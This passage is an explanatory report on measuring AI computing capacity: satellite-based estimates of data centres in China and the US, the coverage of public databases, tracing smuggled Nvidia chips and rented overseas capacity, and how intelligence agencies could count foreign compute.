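Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how these steps work in a country that publishes little about its AI sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the campus has up to 286 megawatts of IT power for AI, but only about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) data centre in Memphis. Colossus 2 has an estimated 946 megawatts, so Horinger has up to about 30% of its power.

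The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded those in the northern zone because they have few cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to use over ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average, so they need more cooling. The cooling model gave a total of 286 megawatts for the remaining four buildings, which have dense cooling.

Only three of the four buildings were running. In one image, water vapour seems to hang over a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts" because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. The fourth building showed no such signs, and the researchers expect it to open in December 2026.

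The estimate of 286 megawatts also applies only if the buildings are full. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* scales its figures down to about 76% of their full value, because that is the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone. This gives about 216 megawatts for all four buildings and 170 for the three that are running. The adjustment is reasonable but rough, since Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier than the zone's average.

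To convert power to compute, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, they compared this with their estimate of Huawei's sales and found that the campus would have used about 11% of all the 910Cs sold, which is plausible for one of the largest sites in China. The site's compute on a particular day is harder to estimate because the date each building started running is uncertain. The third building raised the estimate from 41,000 to 81,000 H100e, and it started running sometime between 12 May 2026, when it was still unfinished, and 18 August.

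The estimate for Colossus 2 rests on much better evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceX described the site's chips in its S-1, the document US companies file before selling shares to the public. The filing lists 110,000 Nvidia chips with 210 megawatts of "compute power", another 110,000 with 220 megawatts, and a planned expansion of at least 220,000 chips with over 400 megawatts. The servers therefore total 830 megawatts, or 946 after multiplying by the IT overhead of 1.14. Epoch AI used images to judge whether SpaceXAI had finished the expansion. It calculated that by June 2026 the visible cooling could support about 850 megawatts and the power supply about 900.

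These figures for Colossus 2 apply from 15 June 2026, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still gives 946 megawatts in November. The 81,000 H100e at Horinger apply from 18 August, so the 7% for computing capacity is a fair comparison of what the two sites had running in autumn 2026. The 30% for power overstates Horinger's share, because the 286 megawatts include a building that had not yet opened and racks that are probably empty. Counting only what was running, Horinger had 18% of the power of Colossus 2.

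The rest of the gap comes from the chips. The table also includes Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses and which has the most power of any site in the database.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | about 480 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | about 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | about 790 |

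The average chip at Colossus 2 accounts for about 2,150 watts of IT power and has the computing power of 2.5 H100s, while the average chip at Horinger accounts for about 1,500 watts and has the computing power of 0.7 H100s. The Nvidia chips therefore do 3.5 times as much work for 1.4 times the power, or about 2.5 times as much per watt. Dividing the 18% by 2.5 gives the 7%. This gap is largely due to export controls, which keep Huawei on older manufacturing processes that Epoch AI puts in the 5 to 7 nanometre class. There is a smaller gap within the United States, where New Carlisle has 10% more power than Colossus 2 but 26% less compute. This suggests that Amazon's own chips do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's latest.

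Power is therefore a poor measure of compute unless the analyst also knows which chips a site uses. At a campus that Huawei owns, it is fairly safe to assume they are Huawei's Ascend chips. That assumption is less safe at *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, another Inner Mongolia site in Epoch AI's database, where the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The database lists 221 megawatts and 123,000 H100e there, assuming the chips are Ascend 910Cs. If they were smuggled Blackwells running as efficiently as those at Colossus 2, the same power would support about 260,000 H100e.

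### How much of the world the databases cover

The coverage of public databases has grown quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) introduced a dataset of over 500 systems, covering an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. In November 2025, 404 Media reported that Epoch AI's newer database of data centres covered 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered. By September 2026 that database included 86 sites and covered 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46%.

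The newer database covers a larger share with about a sixth as many entries because so much compute is now in a few very large sites. The five largest it lists together have about 4.4 million H100e, more than twice Zakaria's estimate for all the chips inside China. Coverage will probably grow more slowly from here because the remaining compute is mostly in smaller sites, which take nearly as much work to research but add much less to the total.

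The 46% estimate also has a wide 90% interval, from 30 to 79%, because both the compute at each site and the world total are uncertain. If the world stock were 30 million H100e, about 16 million would be missing from the database, with a range of 6 to 21 million.

Coverage is best in the United States, where permits are often online. Even there, analysts disagree about large, well-known sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first campus to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

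### The dispute over China's capacity

Estimates for China vary far more. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published figures for the country's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own count for SemiAnalysis covers more than 1,000 facilities belonging to over 60 operators and totalling over 24 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind this count and the article also advertises it, so the firm gains if readers think the free estimates are unreliable. Only paying customers can check its list of buildings.

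Some of the disagreement is about which projects to count. Besides the 24 gigawatts that exist, SemiAnalysis lists about 20 gigawatts of projects with dates and another 30 gigawatts that companies have only announced. Adding all three gives about 74 gigawatts, three times the existing capacity.

Figures for computing speed are also hard to reconcile. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the intelligence vendor Strider and the think tank SCSP, cites a count of more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024, and projects a capacity of over 750 exaflops. Yet *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an official total of 788 exaflops already in place by June 2025. Finished sites can't have more capacity than finished and planned sites together, so either the list of projects was incomplete or the two totals define capacity differently.

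The 24 gigawatts also cover data centres of every kind, not just those used for AI. SemiAnalysis plans to add a breakdown for AI later. At Horinger's ratio of about 480 H100e per megawatt, Zakaria's estimate of 1.8 million H100e inside China would need about 3.8 gigawatts, or roughly a sixth of the total. Multiplying all 24 gigawatts by the same ratio would give more than 11 million H100e, several times what chip sales can account for.

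National electricity statistics provide a rough check on the overall figure. Data centres use about 1.68% of China's electricity, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*. China consumes around 10 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, so its data centres draw about 19 gigawatts on average. For the sites in its own database, Epoch AI gives ranges of 20 to 50% for the power that cooling and other overheads add, and 60 to 80% for the share of capacity in use. If SemiAnalysis's 24 gigawatts are IT power and the same ranges apply, the expected draw is 17 to 29 gigawatts, or somewhat less if many halls are empty. The SemiAnalysis figure is therefore consistent with the electricity statistics, but an estimate of 2 gigawatts would be far too low and one of 100 far too high.

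### What images miss, and what heat and power data add

Small sites are the largest gap in coverage. Epoch AI generally includes American data centres only if they will reach about 100 megawatts, though it uses a lower threshold abroad. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would fall below the American threshold, at about 85 megawatts, if it ran on Blackwells as efficiently as Colossus 2. Smaller clusters can fit inside an existing office block or factory, where their cooling may not stand out from other tenants' cooling.

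The cooling model also does not work for some large data centres. Amazon's standard building has no obvious external fans, although it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space, but an owner who wanted to hide a site could choose a less efficient design.

Images also show little about how heavily a site is used. Moving fans show that a building is running, but it could be at a tenth of its capacity or all of it. Thermal infrared cameras, which measure surface temperature, may help. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a satellite that takes thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using it to look for heat from roofs, chillers and substations, but did not test the idea. Infrared will probably be better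 for telling a busy building from an idle one than for measuring how much power a building uses, because an evaporative cooling tower carries away much of its heat as water vapour and may itself stay fairly cool. Epoch AI already uses some thermal images from drones to judge when a data centre has started up, but the drones have to fly close to the site.

Data on the power supply, such as the number of gas turbines, can set an upper limit on how much power a site uses. The turbines for Colossus 2 are across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, and estimates of their number kept rising in spring 2026. Campaigners who sued xAI in April believed there were 33, and the state regulator later confirmed 46. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. All three numbers could have been right on different days. Determining how much power a site actually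 uses requires meter readings, which utilities seldom publish for individual customers.

Even a meter reading would not show who uses a data centre's computers. Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2 alongside SpaceXAI, based on the companies' announcements and the S-1 filing. For many other sites, the rental agreements are secret.

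## Tracing diverted chips and rented capacity

Resale deals and rental agreements leave paperwork, some of it public. Analysts search purchase notices, shipping records and company filings to find out who has a chip or who is using it, and they have traced individual shipments to Chinese buyers this way. But the documented cases cover very little of the trade, so every published total for smuggling depends on a guess about how much has gone unnoticed.

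### Joining the records

Chinese universities, ministries and military units often publish what they want to buy and which supplier won the contract, sometimes including the exact chip model. Customs records, which data firms collect and resell for some countries, typically give the sender, recipient, value and a description of the goods. Company registers list directors and shareholders.

A procurement notice doesn't show where the supplier got the chips, and a customs record covers only one leg of the chips' journey. Analysts connect the two by looking for the same company, address or website in both. All Eyes on Wagner, a group of open-source investigators, gives an example in *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025). Trade data showed a Vietnamese company sending a Hong Kong firm 8 Nvidia A100 chips in July 2024 and 16 in October. A trade association's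 records linked the Vietnamese company to the website of a Chinese one. The group identified six such shipments, worth $642,060 in all, bound for two Chinese companies.

C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used the same method on a larger scale for a New York Times investigation in August 2024. It reviewed over 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated Chinese organisations that had bought restricted Nvidia chips since the controls of October 2022. Some were on the Entity List, the US blacklist of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. C4ADS also found a Vietnamese company that seemed to be importing servers with restricted chips from Taiwan, and that had sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing. The trade records lack serial numbers, so nobody can use them to show that the machines sent to Beijing were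 the ones imported from Taiwan.

Data vendors do this work too. Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for the company WireScreen and mapped 374 companies involved in the purchases, including shell companies. C4ADS takes some of its ownership information from WireScreen, so the two groups' findings are not fully independent.

### Fifty-six chips and fifty shipments

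In a study published on 9 September 2026, C4ADS reported that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips under contracts dated from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. The chips cost $1.7 million in total, or about $30,000 each. Buyers often included them in large orders for many products, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products (C4ADS, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, 2026).

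One buyer was the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the same ministry that publishes China's official compute total. It awarded a contract for four A100s to a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. The chips were for a "communications management platform". Other examples in the fact sheet are weaker. Shanghai Maritime University had asked for two A800s and ten gaming cards but had not yet awarded the contract. Peking University's health science centre bought restricted networking equipment, which is useful for building a cluster but is not an AI chip.

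A recent purchase also doesn't show when a chip entered China. Nvidia made the A800, a version of the A100, for Chinese buyers, who bought about 121,000 before the United States restricted it in October 2023, according to ChinaTalk. A university that buys an A800 today may be getting old stock that was imported legally. The 56 chips are a minimum count of restricted chips bought, and some may never have been smuggled.

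The true number of purchases is almost certainly much higher. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so it left out servers listed without a chip model. Minzu University of China, for example, bought a "facial recognition server" that could contain almost any chip. The search also covered only half a year of government records, and private companies seldom publish their purchases.

C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average. At $20,000 to $40,000 per chip, the range of published prices for an H100, the 50 shipments would have contained roughly 335 to 670 chips. This total is also a minimum, because the analysts could count a shipment only if they had its customs record and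 the record described the chips accurately enough to identify them.

### Megaspeed

The third part of the study covers Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing capacity. Bloomberg and the New York Times reported that it was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, bringing in $4.6 billion worth from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS traced its ownership to a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. CNA's *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) identifies the controlling shareholder as Alice Huang, whom American officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies that she was involved in espionage.

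A stock count is better evidence of diversion than a company's ownership, which can justify an investigation but doesn't show where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes Bloomberg reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but that Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100e, because most of them seem to be Blackwells.

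Some of the missing chips could be uninstalled rather than diverted. An October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office summarises press reports that Megaspeed had near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore and that American officials had found chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. If Nvidia counted only installed equipment, boxed chips would account for part of the gap.

The official case against Megaspeed grew much stronger in late 2026. The US Commerce Department blacklisted seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, three of them with Megaspeed in their names (Hanson, 2026, *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*). On 8 December prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing three men of diverting servers to China "on behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers" (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment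 With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*). One defendant, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, allegedly had a broker use a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers and ship them to Megaspeed (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). Prosecutors have not charged Alice Huang, and no court has yet tested these allegations. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

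Nvidia's position has also shifted. On 1 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Two days later he told the Senate only that he "did not believe" at the time that it was doing so. He also told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

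### From a dozen cases to a national total

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the first detailed estimate of total smuggling. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at about 140,000, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI later extended the estimate to the end of 2025.

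| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's by number of chips but 47% higher in H100 equivalents, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

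Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first starts from chips that left the legal supply chain:

smuggled total = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that came to light

The group found 12 cases in indictments and press investigations, totaling about 282,000 H100e. It had to guess the other two numbers. For the share of smuggling that becomes public, it used a middle value of 25% and a range of 10 to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

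A simple calculation shows how much the total depends on that guess. If half of the alleged chips reached China, that makes 141,000 H100e. The total is then about 560,000 if a quarter of all smuggling has come to light, 1.4 million if 10% has, and 176,000 if 80% has. Epoch AI's full simulation gave similar results, with a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which can't be determined from the cases themselves.

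The documented total is also fragile, because two cases account for almost 90% of it. One is the 111,000 H100e missing from Megaspeed. The other is the original Supermicro case, in which prosecutors alleged in March 2026 that employees had diverted $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100e. That indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China, though Epoch AI reads other passages as implying that at least half did. Epoch AI treated the buyer in that case and Megaspeed as separate companies, but the December indictment connects Megaspeed to the same defendants, so the total may include some servers twice.

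The second method starts from the black market inside China:

smuggled total = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that go through sellers

Reporters provided most of the data. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops the next month. Following CNAS, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, or 117,000 chips in total. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to 143,000. The number of sellers is fairly well grounded, but the highest estimate of chips per seller is almost 60 times the lowest.

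This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e for the two years combined. Its agreement with the first method is encouraging, but the two share some evidence, as five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in Epoch AI's list of resales. The three published totals aren't independent either. ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI reused CNAS's assumptions about sellers. If CNAS was badly wrong about how many chips a typical seller handles, all three estimates would be off in the same direction.

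### Trackers and location software

A location tracker in a shipment can show directly that the goods went somewhere other than their declared destination, as long as the device works and stays with them. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they considered likely to end up in China. The results can't be scaled up to a national total, because officials chose shipments that already looked suspicious. Trackers in a random sample of shipments would measure the share that smugglers divert, which researchers have to guess in published estimates.

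A tracker in the packaging is also no help once somebody has unpacked the server. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, runs on the customer's machines instead. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes it as judging location from server data and communication delays. Delays are useful because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond:

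greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometres of that computer. It can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is ambiguous, since a congested network can delay a reply from a nearby chip.

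The check also has to establish which chip is responding. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants used "dummy" servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had gone to China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) explains that the software can verify a GPU's integrity cryptographically. That test should be much harder to fool with an empty replica than a visual inspection is.

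On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software covers over 100,000 GPUs so far, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. It is unlikely to cover chips that have already disappeared into China. A covered chip that stops reporting may have been stolen, broken or switched off, so somebody still has to visit the site to find out which.

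Nvidia had earlier objected to proposals for stronger controls built into the chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer argued that hidden access points or remote "kill switches" would give hackers a way in. A few days before, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained such features. Software that the customer installs, and whose code is public, partly avoids both concerns. But it depends on the customer's cooperation, which is a serious weakness if the customer is smuggling the chips.

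### Chips that stay where they are

A location check would not flag any chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia, because the chip is at the location listed in its export papers. Until November 2026 such rentals were generally legal, subject to restrictions on certain users and uses. Smuggling estimates exclude these rentals, yet Zakaria's figures for ChinaTalk imply that Chinese firms were renting about a million H100e abroad, more than a third of the compute available to them.

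*ByteDance's $2.5 Billion Malaysia Play Exposes the Limits of AI Export Controls* (2026), a summary of press coverage, reports that ByteDance planned to use 36,000 Nvidia B200s through a Malaysian cloud company, and that Nvidia and American authorities considered the arrangement lawful. At 2.5 H100e per chip, this single deal would provide about 90,000 H100e, slightly more than the estimate for Huawei's whole campus at Horinger.

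Journalists can sometimes identify the users of rented chips from the supplier's paperwork, but the work is laborious, which may explain why outsiders have identified so few tenants. The New York Times reviewed thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts, visited sites in three regions and interviewed more than a dozen people. It found that Aivres, a Californian server maker, had exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, as Asia Times reports. Chinese customers including ByteDance and Alibaba ultimately used the servers. Aivres is not on the Entity List, although its Chinese parent company, Inspur, has been since 2023.

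Connecting a particular AI model to a particular data centre is even harder. The White House has asserted that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model in Thailand. Trade records could show that suitable chips went there, and satellite images could show a building with enough power, but neither would show what ran on the chips. Confirmation would have to come from the cloud company's records, Moonshot, informants or intercepted messages. At the Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, spoke more generally of "reports" that Chinese developers were using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

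The Business Times reported in *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) that by early November Chinese AI companies expected Washington to act and were hurrying to secure Nvidia capacity. Later that month the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop companies from getting around export controls by renting computers in third countries. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the department considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the requirement covers chips for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

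Nvidia supports the rule and has asked Congress to give it a firmer legal basis. Richard Rudometkin, the sales chief of an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told the trade magazine CRN that he favours safeguards against "bad players" but fears "vilifying an entire region". His customers there had already passed background checks and now face another round.

The rule could also produce better data. Officials need to know who will use the chips before they decide on a licence, so applications should give them a partial list of foreign data centres and their tenants. The list's accuracy will depend on how well companies know their own customers, since a tenant can rent through a subsidiary or a reseller. In those cases, officials would have to trace the tenant's ownership through the same company registers that C4ADS used for Megaspeed.

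## What intelligence agencies can collect on foreign compute

A tenant who rents chips through a chain of subsidiaries can stay hidden from investigators who use only company registers. An intelligence agency can also recruit an employee of the cloud company, read the company's email or trace its payments. These methods could show which chips are in a building, who really uses them and for what purpose. Agencies publish almost nothing about how much they use these methods on AI compute, so most claims about what they could learn come from researchers and former officials.

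### Human sources

Human intelligence, or HUMINT, comes from people with access to secrets. One such person can sometimes settle a question that satellite images leave open. For example, a technician who had seen the servers at VNET's Bayin Ulanqab site would know whether the chips were Huawei's or smuggled Blackwells. If they were Blackwells, the estimate of the site's computing capacity would roughly double.

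Human sources are also the best way to learn intent. A cluster for a covert project can have the same chips, power supply and cooling as one that runs a chatbot, and may differ only in how a few officials plan to use it.

Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, argues that CIA case officers, who recruit and handle sources, are poorly prepared to collect useful intelligence on AI topics such as chip supply chains, export-control evasion and the performance of leading models. Headquarters can ask officers for specialised information, but Mulligan considers this too reactive for a fast-moving technology. An officer who has received no request may not recognise valuable information when they hear it. Mulligan would give every case officer basic training in AI, which he considers more important than having a few experts. He served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014 and makes few claims about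 current operations, so the agency may have fixed some of these problems since then.

AI also makes it harder to use human sources. A would-be informant can use a language model to invent a plausible career and a steady supply of false reports, backed by forged documents and photographs. A false report of a secret cluster would be hard to disprove, because failing to find the building is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Cameras with facial recognition make meetings with real sources more dangerous. Mulligan still expects human sources to become more valuable, partly because agencies will need them to check data from technical collection that an adversary may have faked.

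### Signals interception

Signals intelligence (SIGINT) comes from intercepting communications and breaking into computer networks. It is well suited to identifying the real user of rented chips, because a cloud company's billing records and job logs show which customer used which machines and when. Such records could settle where Moonshot trained Kimi K3.

IFP suggests collecting from Chinese laboratories' IT systems and from the companies that service those systems. A service company is an attractive target because it may hold passwords for many clients. Interception can also supply the missing power data. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests obtaining data from a country's electricity grid by espionage. A site built for 100 megawatts that draws only 20 is probably half-empty or mostly idle, which a photograph of its roof would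 not show.

A careful covert project would encrypt its messages and keep its cluster off outside networks. It would still need electricity, spare parts and staff, and its utilities and suppliers may be less careful.

### Imagery and infrared

Spy satellites can help establish whether an unannounced site exists and is operating. Their exact capabilities are secret, but an agency's main advantage over public analysts may be knowing where to look. Public analysts rarely find a data centre without a written clue. An agency can start from an intercepted message or a source's report and then point a satellite at the site.

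American agencies also buy commercial images. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the spy satellites, does most of the buying, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency sets the requirements. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) says that the purchases do not match the requirements well and that this has led to shortfalls in basic coverage. Such gaps would be a particular problem for anyone searching a whole country for unknown sites.

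The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed a bill that would enforce limits on what satellite companies with government contracts can publish when an image is sensitive and could harm national security. If officials defined "sensitive" broadly, they could restrict some of the images that independent researchers use to count data centres.

Infrared images are especially promising, according to Wasil and colleagues, because large numbers of chips give off heat that is difficult to mask. An owner could try to hide it by building underground or by pumping the heat into a large body of water. A simple calculation shows why water would help:

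temperature rise = heat released per second ÷ (mass of water passing per second × specific heat of water)

A 100-megawatt site on a river flowing at 100 cubic metres per second would warm the water by about 0.24°C once the discharge had fully mixed. The water near the outlet would be warmer, so the owner would have to spread the discharge to hide it, and the pumps and pipes needed for that might reveal the site.

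### Supply-chain and financial intelligence

Governments can combine records that private analysts see only in part or not at all, including customs files, export licence applications and banks' reports of suspicious payments. A customs record may show only that a shell company received servers, but payment records may show who supplied the money and therefore who really owns them. Wasil and colleagues suggest requiring banks to flag unusual purchases of AI hardware, which officials could compare with customs data. Smugglers can respond by adding more layers of shell companies, and a state can avoid border checks by making its own chips.

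Estimating domestic production requires information from inside the factories:

working dies = silicon wafers processed × dies per wafer × yield

Yield is the share of dies that work, and manufacturers guard it closely. If analysts knew the number of wafers but could only place the yield between 30 and 60%, their estimate of output would be uncertain by a factor of two. A source at the factory or an intercepted production report could remove most of that uncertainty. Public estimates of Huawei's output in a single year differ by a factor of three or more, so yield may be the most useful secret an agency could obtain about the company.

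### Combining the evidence

No single method can establish the existence, size, user and purpose of a hidden cluster. Analysts who combine all of them, known as all-source analysts, have to decide how much each piece of evidence should change their view. The logic is easiest to see with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if there is a cluster ÷ chance of seeing it if there is not)

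Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that an unmarked industrial building contains a large AI cluster, which is odds of 1 to 9. (The numbers in this example are invented.) An infrared image then shows steady heat day and night, which is three times as likely if the building contains a cluster as if it doesn't. Records show a shell company buying network cables for the address, which is four times as likely if there is a cluster. A source also reports seeing AI servers there, which is five times as likely. Multiplying the initial odds by these three factors gives odds of 60 to 9, or a probability of 87%.

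Multiplying is only valid if the evidence is independent. If the source heard the story from the broker who sold the cables, the purchase and the report are partly the same evidence. Agencies call this circular reporting, and it is easy to miss when each report conceals where its information came from. Using only the image and the source's report gives odds of 15 to 9, or about 63%.

American analysts express such probabilities in standard words. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, "likely" or "probably" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95%, and "almost certainly" 95 to 99%. In its threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judged that instability and hardship in Cuba and Haiti would "almost certainly" continue, and that official border crossings "probably" remain the main entry point for illegal drugs. The Senate committee's bill would write the directive's standards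 into law.

Analysts state their confidence separately from the probability, because confidence describes the quality of the evidence. They might write that the building in the example very likely contains an AI cluster, and that they have moderate confidence in this judgement because only one person has seen the servers.

Agencies would also give a range for the site's computing capacity. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power could hold about 48,000 H100e if its chips were as inefficient as those at Huawei's Horinger campus, or 118,000 if they were as efficient as those at Colossus 2. Identifying the chips would narrow the range far more than a sharper photograph would. Whether to trust such assessments depends on how accurately agencies have estimated concealed weapons programmes in the past.

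### The Institute for Progress proposals

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed reorganising American intelligence collection on Chinese AI. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, would join the CIA and the FBI in a single organisation devoted to Chinese technology, with staff working in one place under common leadership and on shared computer systems. They would collect intelligence from Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, lead researchers and chip companies. The White House would establish the organisation through a classified memorandum, and the agencies would hire AI specialists from the private sector to help interpret the results.

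IFP also wants all analysts of Chinese technology, including those in military intelligence and at the agency that studies satellite images, to have access to all the raw HUMINT and SIGINT on their subject. Analysts often work from edited reports that leave out details about the source. Raw access would help with the problem Mulligan describes, since a chip specialist might recognise a part number that a general reporter had cut. It would also make circular reporting easier to spot. But every additional reader increases the risk of a leak that exposes a source, and protecting sources is one reason agencies resist outside direction.

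IFP separately recommends that the agencies monitor foreign compute without the other country's cooperation. It reasons that checks at declared data centres are useful only if the other side has no large undeclared ones. Governments might also want an agreement before the technology for those checks is ready, and would then have to rely even more on intelligence. The agencies would combine human sources, interception, satellite and infrared images, and an account of the chip supply chain. IFP bases this proposal on how American intelligence supports the IAEA by tracking fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a nuclear bomb.

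The comparison works well for production, because fissile material and advanced chips both come from a small number of specialised plants. It works less well for finding chips that have already left the plants because, unlike plutonium, they are traded by the million and emit no radiation to identify them. IFP also doesn't specify how small a cluster the agencies should be able to find, although that would largely determine the cost, since a million undeclared H100e are much easier to find than 10,000.

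### What official documents disclose

Recent public documents show what American legislators want to know about foreign compute, but very little of what agencies have learned. The 2026 threat assessment is more than 30 pages long, and only about one page is on AI. It calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

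The best guide to what Congress wants to know is the U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), a bill that Senators Husted and Warner introduced in August 2026. It would require a report on Chinese AI within 180 days and then every year for three years. The report would cover China's total AI computing capacity, the chips held by the five best-equipped Chinese organisations, the location and power of the data centres used for advanced AI, and the production capacity and yields of Chinese chip factories. For the most important Chinese models, officials would also have to report which chips the developers used, how they acquired them, where the clusters are and how the developers access them.

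Independent analysts have been trying to compile the same information from public sources. The bill suggests that Congress does not regularly receive it in this form, but the agencies may still have it, and may have a classified estimate of China's total. The Commerce Department's published figure for Huawei's output in 2025 may rest partly on secret sources.

The Senate Intelligence Committee knows of no established process for giving the president and Congress a full account of the security risks before the government approves a major AI export. Its bill would require such an assessment at least 90 days before each licence, including a description of how the agencies would check that the buyer complies with the terms. Officials may already share intelligence informally when they consider licences.

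Spending is no easier to trace. The administration requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal year 2027, but the breakdown is in a classified annex. The House Intelligence Committee wants much more money for AI, but its published summary covers the agencies' own use of AI models and doesn't mention a count of foreign compute. Outsiders can't tell how many people work on the subject or whether anyone keeps a running total of that compute.

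### Why no agency can count the whole world

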